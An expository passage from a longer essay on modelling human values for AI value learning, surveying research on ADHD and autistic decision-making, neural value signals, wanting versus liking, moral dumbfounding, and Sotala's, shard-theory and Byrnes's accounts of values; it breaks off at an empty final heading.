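People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have persistent difficulty with attention, impulsiveness or both. About 2.5% of adults have the condition. In experiments, people with ADHD tend to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later more strongly than other people do. *Do ADHD Symptoms, Executive Function, and Study Strategies Predict Temporal Reward Discounting*, a pilot study of college students, describes two meta-analyses that found this. In one of them, Jackson and MacKillop found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations in under-18s and 0.40 in adults, with no sign that journals had published only the positive results.

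That difference between groups is reliable, but it is a weak guide to an individual. With a gap of 0.40, a randomly chosen adult with ADHD would discount the future more steeply than a randomly chosen adult without it only about 61% of the time. The adult figure also comes mostly from people recruited through clinics. *Working memory and decision making in children with ADHD* describes a review of five studies of children, only three of which found steeper discounting with ADHD. In most of the five, younger children and those with lower IQs discounted more steeply.

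Psychologists often describe discounting with a formula that *Symptoms of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Are Associated with Sub-Optimal and Inconsistent Temporal* *Decision Making* gives:

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures how steeply someone discounts delayed rewards. In the Friday offer of $20 now or $30 in a month, the $30 is worth about $23 today to a person with a k of 0.01 per day, so she waits, but only about $16 to a person with a k of 0.03, so she takes the $20. An AI that assumed a typical k of 0.01 would have to treat the second person's choice as a random slip or suppose that she has some special use for money today.

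Steep discounting may not be the whole explanation. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire (C-QDQ)* summarises the psychologist Edmund Sonuga-Barke's suggestion that people with ADHD also come to dislike waiting itself. Suppose a second woman has a k of 0.01 but finds any month-long wait as unpleasant as losing $4. The $30 is then worth about $19 to her, so she too takes the $20.

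The two women choose differently when both sums are multiplied by ten. The steep discounter values $300 in a month at about $158 and still takes the $200. The woman who dislikes waiting values it at about $227, if her dislike does not grow with the sum, so she waits. Something pleasant to do in the meantime might make the second woman willing to wait for the $30, but it would not change the first woman's choice. The second woman is not making a mistake when she refuses to wait, because the unpleasant wait is part of what she gets if she chooses the $30.

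### Different settings or a different model

The steep discounter differs from a typical person only in the value of k, but the woman who dislikes waiting needs a model with an additional term. The same question arises for autistic people: do they differ from typical people only in their parameter values, or do they need a different model? This matters to a value learner because it can estimate new parameter values from a person's choices, but a missing term will distort every estimate.

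Molins and colleagues' study illustrates differences in parameter settings. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which someone proposes how to split €20 and the participant accepts or rejects the offer. If the participant rejects it, neither player gets anything. Autistic participants accepted about 21 of 45 offers, and the others about 14. In the usual form of the model the researchers fitted, the utility of accepting is the money offered minus α times its shortfall from what the player regards as fair. α measures how much the player minds unfairness, and a consistency parameter has the same role as β. The average α was 0.40 in the autistic group and 0.87 in the other, while consistency was similar.

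If the fair share is €10, an offer of €4 has a utility of 1.6 for someone with an α of 0.40 and about −1.2 for someone with an α of 0.87. If each person chose as consistently as their group does on average, the first would accept about 64% of the time and the second about 41%. An AI that assumed the typical α would therefore misjudge which offers an autistic person is likely to refuse.

However, Molins and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so their analysis could only find differences in the model's settings. The α setting is also hard to interpret. If it measured how much people value fairness, autistic people should score lower on fairness in questionnaires, but Greenberg and colleagues found equal or higher scores. Perhaps autistic participants object to unfair offers as much as anyone but see less point in giving up money to punish a player who, in this experiment, was imaginary.

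Shah and colleagues argue for a different model, in which autistic people follow rules in the framing task and leave bodily feelings out, even when they perceive them well. To test how well participants perceived their bodies, they asked them to count their own heartbeats without taking their pulse. Among non-autistic people, those who counted more accurately showed larger framing effects (a correlation of 0.55), which fits the idea that a feeling about the word "lose" sways the choice. Among autistic people the correlation was only 0.14. The two correlations differed significantly in their analysis, but with 20 autistic participants, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.55. The evidence for separate strategies is therefore weak. Greenberg and colleagues found a comparable pattern in moral values. A liking for systems went with higher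 fairness scores among 85 autistic people (a correlation of 0.24) but not among 173 others (−0.04).

The distinction between settings and models is also blurry. A model with a weight for bodily feelings can represent both of Shah and colleagues' groups if the weight can be zero, and a model with a penalty for waiting can represent people who don't mind waiting. Any difference in structure can become a difference in settings if the model is large enough. In practice, it matters whether the model includes the settings on which neurodivergent people differ, and researchers who study only typical people may never notice that these are needed. Including them would also help the model represent other people, such as the one in ten who have alexithymia.

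Predictability may be one such setting. In *Autistic Adults Avoid Unpredictability in Decision-Making*, Macchia, Albantakis and colleagues (2024) gave 32 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults a gambling game with four decks of cards. One deck paid $100 on most cards but occasionally cost $1,250, so it lost money in the long run. Non-autistic players gradually abandoned it, while autistic players chose it more often as the game went on. Under a typical model, this is poor learning. Macchia and colleagues suggest that autistic players were avoiding unpredictability, since the deck nearly always produced a win. If so, an AI that steered them to the more profitable decks would override something they value. But the game also had a profitable deck with frequent, smaller wins, so a wish for predictability cannot be the only reason they chose the losing one.

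These studies cover only some autistic people. Macchia and colleagues excluded anyone with an IQ of 70 or below, Dempsey and colleagues excluded a child with low intellectual ability, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that their online results may not apply to autistic people with an intellectual disability. People who cannot fill in a questionnaire or follow a gambling game also have values, and an AI would have to learn those values in some other way.

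## The search for a single value signal in the brain

If a brain signal showed how much each thing was worth to a person, researchers could in principle read her values from it, even if she could not fill in a questionnaire or follow a gambling game. Such a signal would also support the many models that give each option a single number. Some neuroscientists think they found one in the 2000s, while others think the activity reflects attention, habit or something else that usually accompanies value. This disagreement makes the requirement of integration with other sciences hard to apply.

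### One scale for unlike things

Someone deciding between an evening with a friend and paid overtime has to compare things that share no unit. According to the common currency hypothesis, her brain places both on a single scale of value, and she chooses whichever is higher. Sripada (2026) defends this hypothesis in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. His definition requires the scale to show how much better one option is than another, so a ranking alone would not count.

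One argument for the hypothesis is that a single scale would be efficient. Ten goods form 45 pairs, so a brain without a common scale might need 45 exchange rates to trade off any good against any other. With a common scale it needs ten numbers, and if one food stops being nourishing, one number changes instead of nine exchange rates. Experiments are still needed to find out whether brains have such a scale.

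The best-known experiment appeared in Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006). They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts, one on the left and one on the right, and the monkeys chose by moving their eyes. The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the brain just above the eyes. The amounts at which a monkey took each juice equally often gave its exchange rate between the two juices. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), one unit of grape juice is worth three of apple.

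Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose firing varied with the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey took it. Other neurons varied with the value of whichever juice it chose, and others only with which juice it chose. If the monkey in the example can have two units of grape juice or five of apple, these are worth 6 and 5 measured in apple juice, so it usually takes the grape. When it does, a neuron for the value of the apple offer fires at its rate for 5, and a neuron for the chosen value fires at its rate for 6. The chosen-value neuron should respond equally when the monkey chooses one unit of grape juice and when it chooses three of apple, although they differ in taste and volume.

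Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons, and the activity of 505 of them (54%) varied with the offers. Fewer than 5% responded to the side on which a juice appeared or the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes, so it is unlikely that most of the neurons were simply preparing a movement.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), the same two researchers offered three juices in pairs. The signal for each juice stayed the same whichever juice it was paired with. Values that do not depend on the alternatives make preferences transitive, as a utility function requires.

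Later work looked at factors other than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, review experiments in which the signals also reflected delay, probability and physical effort. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity reflected the value implied by that trade. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys bundles of two rewards. The monkeys tired of one reward faster than the other as they consumed them, and the neural signals changed accordingly.

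Damage to the area gives evidence about causes. A monkey that has just eaten its fill of one food normally chooses another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that this shift largely disappears after damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex, although basic food preferences remain. Human patients with damage to the area made circular choices between foods more often than comparable people.

### Scans of people

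Neuroscientists rarely record single neurons in people. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 fMRI studies of subjective value. In some regions, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others, perhaps because these regions respond to anything important, good or bad. Activity mostly rose with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain, and in the ventral striatum, deeper inside. This held for money and for rewards such as food.

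Scanning studies measure value in many ways, and combining them could blur the result. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the brain*, therefore combined only studies that used one kind of auction, 24 of them with 731 participants in total. Each participant bids on an item, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Her best strategy is to bid the most she would pay. Activity in the same two regions, among others, was higher when participants bid more.

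These analyses leave little doubt that activity in those places rises with what people will pay or choose, but they are weaker evidence for a common currency. A scan averages activity over small blocks of tissue that each contain a vast number of neurons, so food and money could activate the same block through different neurons. Experiments in which people trade one kind of reward for another give more direct evidence. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which is sceptical of a common currency, describes one in which activity in this part of the brain tracked people's exchange rate between money and the sight of attractive faces.

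The location of the value signal also raises problems. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, compared 466 experiments and found that the value regions overlap considerably with the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people are not concentrating on a task. Activity there could therefore come from several things besides valuing. Human scans also tend to show value signals closer to the middle of the brain than monkey recordings do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this discrepancy puzzling because there are few connections between the two areas.

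### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brain activity rises and falls with value, but they deny that brains normally choose by calculating it. Researchers infer the value of an option from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value. For example, a monkey pays more attention to a juice it prefers and prepares to drink it more vigorously, so neurons that tracked attention or vigour would appear to track value.

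The signals might also identify options without measuring their value. In an experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, monkeys saw pictures that promised one of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres. The researchers could tell from orbitofrontal activity which amount a monkey was considering. But a brain could have a distinct pattern for each amount without representing 0.10 as twice 0.05, just as a jersey number identifies a player without measuring anything. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the signal is a currency, a new combination of two offers of 0.1 millilitres should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2. They knew of nobody who had tried it.

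Hayden and Niv also cite a 1999 experiment in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. They think this looks like the result of a comparison rather than a value that goes into one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain it by range adaptation. The same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and cars in the afternoon, and a neuron with a limited firing rate has to rescale to cover both. This explanation is reasonable and fits the finding that the signal for a juice does not change with the alternative. But on either explanation, nobody can tell how much something is worth from a firing rate alone.

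Hayden and Niv then describe ways of choosing that need no overall value. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents and, if they differ enough, take the cheaper one without considering anything else. Such rules reproduce many known departures from utility theory, including the choices Allais described.

Brains might also learn directly what to do. In one family of learning algorithms, a program tries actions, then raises the probability of those that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The program may end up always pulling the third lever, with a weight of 1 for that lever and 0 for the others. These weights don't show that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

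An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people learn in a similar way. Participants learned which option in one pair won more often and, separately, which option in another pair lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the losing option, which had been the right answer in its own pair. An AI that took these choices as evidence of value would conclude that people would rather lose than win. The same result might occur if the brain rescales values to each situation, an explanation Hayden and Niv concede is possible for related effects such as decoys. Under either explanation, the choices do not come from one stable scale.

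### What survives of the common currency

Sripada responds by widening the hypothesis. The program with four levers adjusts its weights in response to the total reward it receives, which can combine food, safety and anything else. So he argues that a common currency operates while an agent learns, even if it plays no part at the moment of choice. He makes a similar argument about shortcuts like the flat-hunter's rule. He concedes that a person using such a rule doesn't choose between the flats by their overall value, but thinks she chooses the rule by its value, which depends on how accurate it has been and how much effort it takes.

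Some evidence supports this second claim. In experiments Sripada cites, people switched to a more laborious way of choosing when the stakes rose, but only if it made their choices more accurate. A simple habit of trying harder for larger rewards would not produce that pattern. Sripada admits that the evidence as a whole is "certainly not decisive".

He also distinguishes a currency in the brain from the utility functions of economics. Inconsistent preferences rule out a utility function, but a scale in the brain could produce them, because attention and noise affect where each option falls on it. This would correct the noisily rational model's mistake about the red and blue buses. If people favour the car when they attend to comfort and both buses when they attend to cost, the buses share the trips on which people attend to cost, and the car keeps its half.

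The wider hypothesis is easier to defend but less useful to a value learner. An engineer who wants to read off what each option is worth to a person needs those values to be present when the person chooses, or at least stored somewhere. If the values only shaped the person's learning, the engineer could find out which lever the person will pull, but not which one the person would want if the third and fourth levers ran out. Sripada says the view would be false if most of the mechanisms he lists turned out not to exist, so it is testable in principle, though a failure in any one area would only narrow its scope.

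Experiments that interfere with the brain have not settled the dispute either. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the lateral part of the orbital cortex while mice chose between juices. The mice's choices became more erratic, and their exchange rates between juices shifted unpredictably. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect on choice from switching off a neighbouring area. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes earlier damage and inactivation experiments as conflicting, and adds that researchers have found value signals in several other regions.

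In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. In their view, the region represents how a task is structured, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including valuable ones. That would explain why damage to it disrupts some choices and not others.

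The safest conclusion for a model of values is that the brain data are consistent with a single scale but do not require one. They support a utility function less strongly than the meta-analyses first suggest, and a model that uses several separate considerations or simple rules fits the same data.

### Wanting and liking

Even if the brain has a common currency for value, it might measure the wrong thing. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which is close to appetite or craving, from liking, which is close to how pleasant something tastes or feels. According to Sotala's summary of his work, the two depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress either one without suppressing the other.

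An experiment with rats shows that wanting something can come before enjoying it, so wanting is not just a memory of past pleasure. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it. When researchers deprived them of salt, the rats began to want the water before they had tasted it in that state, so they could not yet have discovered that they now enjoyed it.

Both sides of the common currency dispute mainly discuss wanting. Hayden and Niv note that their preference-based definition of value excludes liking, and Sripada defines value by its effect on decisions. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of patients with brain damage, distinguishes the value people experience when they receive something, the value they learn to anticipate, and the value that guides their decisions.

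Suppose a smoker's wanting for a cigarette is 8 and his liking for it is 2, while for a walk the numbers are 3 and 6. A model fitted to his choices will rank the cigarette first. If wanting and liking are averaged with equal weight, the cigarette still ranks first, by 5 to 4.5. If liking counts double, the walk ranks first, by 5 to 4. Even a perfect brain measurement of both numbers would not show how to weight them. Weights chosen to best predict what he does would favour wanting, since wanting drives him to act.

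One number per option can therefore be enough to predict a person's behaviour but not to describe what is good for them. Sotala thinks liking matters more than wanting for value learning, and bases his model on that judgement. But people also want things for reasons other than pleasure. A woman training for a marathon may dislike most of the runs and still be right to want them, so a model that ignored wanting would get her values wrong too.

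### Should economics answer to the brain?

Some economists think the search is irrelevant to their subject. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economists study how choices respond to things like prices, incomes and information. Utility in their theory is only a compact description of choices, so no discovery about neurons could refute it. Econlib (2006), in a blog post otherwise critical of them, illustrates this by saying that a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

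Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that standard theory can already describe mistakes. American tourists in London often look left before stepping into the road, and traffic hits them from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer say that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming is unavailable to these tourists, and treat this as a constraint, like a limited budget. Their position is strongest when the aim is to predict a market. Someone forecasting how a tax will affect cigarette sales can use past prices and sales without knowing whether smokers enjoy smoking.

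Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that knowing the mechanism can improve predictions too. Calling the tourist's mistake a constraint leaves out psychologists' knowledge that people handle such automatic responses better with practice and worse when distracted. This knowledge lets one predict that tourists talking on the phone will have more accidents. Past choices are also little help in forecasting demand for a product unlike any people have bought before.

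His best evidence is a study he worked on that measured how much people dislike gambles with unknown odds. The researchers estimated this dislike from each person's choices and found that people with less of it had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Extrapolating to no activity, they predicted a value of 0.85 on their scale for patients with damage there. The choices of such patients gave 0.82. This is a single result, but it directly answers Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that nobody had linked a quantity in a model of choice to brain imaging. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that economists already rely on evidence other than choices, because their theories contain more than choices can reveal.

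Gul and Pesendorfer's argument, like Friedman's, is much weaker when the aim is to help a person. A discipline may restrict itself to questions about choice, but a bystander deciding whether to grab the tourist's arm needs to know whether the tourist looked the wrong way out of habit or doesn't care if a car hits him. Camerer points out that economists who equate choices with preferences avoid the problem of mistaken choices only by assuming that people never make them.

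One part of Gul and Pesendorfer's case does carry over. They suspect neuroeconomists of wanting to act as therapists who decide on people's behalf. Camerer rejects that description and says that anyone who calls a choice a mistake should defend the claim case by case, preferably with evidence from the person's own choices. That is a good rule for an AI too. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, a brain signal cannot settle whether a choice was a mistake until someone has established what the signal means and why it should count for more than the choice.

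### Errors in the borrowed findings

A model that draws on other sciences also takes on their mistakes. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2018), by Gopal Sarma, Adam Safron and Nick Hay, raises this objection and calls for a systematic effort to repeat the key experiments on the neuropsychology of human values before anyone builds AI systems on them. The problem grows with the number of findings a model depends on. If a model needs five independent results and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about one in three.

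Camerer's list of psychological influences on choice includes experiments in which a dose of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, and others in which brief exposure to words or images changed their behaviour. Other researchers later had trouble reproducing several such results, and Camerer noted that the effects of brief exposure wear off quickly. A model that used the 2008 overestimate of how differently autistic people respond to framing would have been badly wrong about them.

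Many studies have linked activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to value, so the link is about as reproducible as anything in the field. Hayden and Niv and their critics disagree about what the link means, and repeating the same experiments would not resolve that dispute. An experiment whose result depends on which interpretation is right might resolve it, such as testing whether the responses to two small offers of juice add up to the response to one large one.

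Revisions to a scientific finding do less damage to a model of human values if engineers can replace that finding without rebuilding the model. For example, if the model has a setting for how steeply a person discounts the future, a corrected estimate changes one number. But a model that defines value as the activity of a particular brain region would have no account of values if a new theory of that region replaced the old one.

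## Values as learned feelings about concepts

Sotala proposed that a person's values are concepts to which she has learned to attach good or bad feelings. He did not tie this model to any brain region. He scored it against his own requirements, and it did well on individual variation, moderately on integration and badly on testability.

### From rewards to feelings

The model starts with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but animals cannot observe how an action affects that number. They can feel hunger, pain and pleasure, so selection should favour animals that find it rewarding to do what helped their ancestors. Sotala cites a simulation in which agents could do nothing to improve their fitness in the first half of their lives. The best reward system for them still rewarded simple actions that they would need later, which may be why children enjoy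 play that has no other immediate benefit.

The brain then learns to estimate future reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, does this with a value function:

value of a situation = reward there + discount × value of the situation that follows

Suppose eating fresh bread gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Standing at the bakery counter is then worth 9, and walking up the street towards the bakery is worth 8.1, even though the street itself gives no reward.

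Nobody is ever in exactly the same situation twice, so these estimates are useful only if the brain groups situations together. Sotala expects it to form concepts that group situations by the rewards they lead to. His evidence is a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program represented some screens similarly, even though they looked different, because their expected rewards were similar. It also kept apart screens that looked alike but had different expected rewards.

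Finally, the brain attaches a feeling to each concept. The woman walking to the bakery finds the thought of it pleasant without calculating 8.1, and in time she may value the place for its own sake. Some values outlast the reward that created them and others fade with it. A boy who took up the piano for his parents' praise may still love it at forty, or may quit when the praise stops. The model allows both outcomes but does not predict which will happen.

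Fear spreads between concepts much as the value function would predict. Someone who was assaulted on a particular street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again. Sotala also describes a person afraid of snakes who refuses trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest one. If meeting a snake is worth minus 10, the zoo is worth minus 9 and the invitation minus 8.1.

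The salt-deprived rats fit Sotala's model less well. He takes them as evidence that the brain recomputes value to suit the state of the body, as a value function should. But the rats had learned only bad things about very salty water, so a stored feeling cannot explain why they began to want it before tasting it again. Their wanting also changed first, whereas he builds his model mainly on liking.

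### Moral feelings

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who later helped develop moral foundations theory, argued in his 2001 social intuitionist model that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence is how people respond to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention birth defects or emotional damage, which the story rules out, and many end up saying they just know it is wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

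Haidt's intuitions include a feeling of approval or disapproval, so Sotala could adopt the theory almost unchanged. He suggests that people may develop an aversion to sex with their siblings, which attaches a strong negative feeling to the concept of incest. Hearing a story about incest triggers this feeling, which produces the judgement.

People's values differ because different things, including their culture, have rewarded or hurt them. Haidt describes temples in Orissa, India, where foreigners and dogs may go near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. A child who grows up with such rules acquires concepts of purity, and feelings about them, that a child elsewhere may lack. The model can represent both children, which is why Sotala scores it well on individual variation.

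Sezener's model got the same score because it allows any reward program. Sotala's has the advantage that researchers can measure feelings separately from choices, by asking people or recording their bodily reactions. They still have to assume that people who report pleasure feel it. Asking would work poorly for people with alexithymia, who struggle to identify their own feelings.

### A known miss

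Sotala names one prediction that his model gets wrong. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory holds that moral judgements come from both quick emotional reactions and slower, less emotional reasoning. It predicts that less emotional people will make more utilitarian judgements, that is, they will more often accept harming one person to save several. Studies have confirmed this, and Patil and colleagues' result for autistic adults with alexithymic traits is consistent with it.

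Suppose a woman's aversion to pushing a man off a bridge has a strength of 8, and her concern for the five people this would save has a strength of 5. She refuses to push. If both are feelings, as in Sotala's model, someone half as emotional has strengths of 4 and 2.5 and also refuses. In Greene's theory, the concern for numbers comes mostly from reasoning, so the less emotional person's aversion falls to 4 while the concern stays at 5, and that person pushes.

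Greene's theory has problems too. The news report *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a recent study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences. If reflection worked mainly by making people count lives, the opposite should have happened. So Sotala's model fails on a finding about emotion that is better supported than Greene's theory, which predicted it.

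Sotala promised that later work would make the model specific enough to yield new predictions. He also admitted that it did not fully explain inner conflict, such as that of an addict who wants to quit but doesn't. Turchin and Denkenberger note in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* that by 2019 he was exploring internal family systems, a theory in which a mind consists of several interacting parts. That theory is more relevant to explaining inner conflict than to producing new predictions.

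### Did the siblings' critics have reasons?

Sotala gave his model a moderate score for integration, partly because it fits Haidt's theory. Researchers have disputed Haidt's evidence. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average) but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

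In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved of the siblings' act, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the siblings and those close to them would escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those asked said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred.

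A third study looked for people who truly had no reason for their disapproval. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral rule is acceptable when it harms nobody. Four of the 14 still disapproved. After interviews about this inconsistency, only one still disapproved and could not resolve it.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, replied that agreeing with a reason is not the same as judging by it. In their first study, 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour also agreed with a reason for condemning it. They therefore excluded only people who both agreed with a reason and had offered it unprompted. That left 8 dumbfounded people in a sample of 110 and 9 in a second sample of 111. They also asked people about boxing and contact sports, and took approval of these as a sign that people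 apply a rule against harm inconsistently. This is a weak test, since someone can accept a boxer's bruises and still object to harm within a family.

The two camps draw different conclusions from similar figures. Royzman and colleagues counted 4 of 53 students (about 8%) as dumbfounded before the interviews, and McHugh and colleagues found rates of 7% and 8%. Haidt's original study of about 30 students suggested a rate of 68%.

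Dumbfounding also occurs outside the West. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted everyone who called an act wrong and admitted having no reason. For the sibling story, 7 of 42 Chinese students and 33 of 181 Indian participants (18%) did so. The Indian rate was higher, at 26%, for a story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five others. The man's death is an obvious reason to object, so people who say they have no reason may just be failing to put one into words. McHugh and colleagues propose that people learn to class acts as wrong through repetition, and rarely discuss taboo acts enough to learn why.

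This evidence weakens Sotala's suggestion about an aversion to incest. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive were much more likely to disapprove, and disgust was not a significant predictor once the analysis included that doubt. His general model is unaffected, because people who expect a relationship to suffer are also predicting a bad outcome, to which unpleasant feelings can attach. The model would have fitted just as well if disgust had been the better predictor, so neither result gives it much support.

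### Foundations, cooperation or harm

Moral psychologists also disagree about where moral feelings come from. Moral foundations theory traces them to several evolved intuitions and places the sibling story under purity. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues instead that morality is a set of seven solutions to recurring problems of cooperation: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, fair division and respect for property. He places the abhorrence of incest under helping family. In 2019 he and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that people regarded these seven kinds of behaviour as good in 961 of 962 cases. This is strong evidence that people everywhere value cooperation, but it does not show that everything they moralise is a form of cooperation.

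The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks all moral judgement concerns harm. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, by Schein and Gray, defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to another mind, and argues that people judge an act by how closely it fits this template. On this view, cultures differ because they see different victims. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, by Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), found about nine meanings of purity in the research literature, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. It concludes that psychologists apply the word to wrongs without obvious harm to another person. This would help explain why purity was the foundation that varied most in meaning between countries.

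Gray's newer evidence concerns politics. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies, which had more than 6,000 participants according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Beliefs about who is vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did, and changing those beliefs in experiments also changed the judgements. Gray is an author of all this work. His theory also risks becoming impossible to refute if anything people condemn counts as a perceived harm.

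Royzman and colleagues' data give mixed evidence on Gray's view. In their third study, 42% of the students thought that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody, which seems to contradict Gray. But when asked why, about 71% of these students mentioned bad consequences in general. According to research quoted in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, people there regard the effects of incest as catastrophic but cannot explain how incest causes them, so they perceive harm and are still dumbfounded.

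When a field is divided, a model of values should fit the findings that all sides accept and leave the disputed question open for each person. All three camps can accept that many moral judgements are quick, that they vary between cultures and that people who condemn an act usually expect harm from it. But the disputed question still matters in practice. Gray and colleagues note that the Brahmins who condemned a son for eating chicken after his father's death believed that it kept the father's soul from the afterlife, but also spoke of pollution. If a son stops believing that his diet affects his father's soul, Gray's theory predicts that his objection will fade, while a theory with a separate sense of purity predicts that it will persist. An AI committed to either theory would misjudge some sons, and it could learn more by asking them.

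Sotala took roughly this approach and did not commit his model to any particular set of moral intuitions. The model is compatible with all the theories of those intuitions, so it would not be undermined if one of them failed or supported if one succeeded.

### Shards and steering systems

In April 2022, someone on an AI safety forum asked for the best account of how values emerge from the brain, in a post titled *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, and a commenter recommended Sotala's paper. Two more detailed accounts appeared that year.

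Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope called their model of human values shard theory. They assume that most of the cortex starts out nearly blank and that simple inborn circuits supply rewards. When a baby happens to drink juice, the reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to the drinking. Later, the sight of juice triggers that activity again. Turner and Pope call such a learned, situation-dependent influence on decisions a shard, and regard a person's values as their collection of shards.

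In shard theory, a value is an influence on choice and need not involve a feeling. The theory also implies that people do not seek reward as such. A woman who has never taken heroin has no shard that pulls her towards it, however rewarding it would be, and her existing shards may steer her away. Sotala's value learner would estimate how much reward she would get from a new way of life and how much she would come to value it. It would need his additional safeguard, which checks whether her present values approve, to reject heroin.

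Shard theory predicts that values depend on context. Someone may ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of him but never give the same sum to save a distant one. According to the theory, only the first child triggers the shards he has built up by caring for people nearby. Psychologists knew about this kind of inconsistency long before the theory appeared in 2022, so it does little to test the theory. The closest thing to a test is a 2023 study by Turner and colleagues of an artificial network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the researchers could partly redirect it by editing the components that tracked the cheese. So training by reward can produce several goals that depend on context, at least in a small network.

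Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex, and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system contains inborn drives and sends signals that train the rest of the brain. In his account, every thought has a valence, a signal of how good or bad the brain rates it. Thoughts with positive valence persist and lead to action, while those with negative valence are dropped. Valence is close to Sotala's affect, but Byrnes separates it from pleasure, so it is nearer to wanting.

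He also explains the salt-deprived rats more specifically. The learning system predicts the taste of salt, and the steering system rates that prediction according to the body's current need, so the rat wants the water before tasting it. If this is right, a rat should not suddenly crave a nutrient in this way if its steering system cannot detect a shortage of it. Researchers could test this, whereas Sotala's account of the rats does not lead to such a definite prediction.

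Byrnes also offers an explanation of inner conflict. A man who is late for work is motivated by the pillow under his head but not by the idea of himself lying in bed. Byrnes would say that the man desires the pillow but does not value staying in bed, because values in the everyday sense are things people are also motivated to see themselves doing. In later work he sketches how particular inborn circuits might produce compassion and a wish for approval, and neuroscientists could refute these claims. But nobody appears to have run an experiment on people to distinguish either Byrnes's account or shard theory from its rivals.

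### An experiment that could refute Sotala's model

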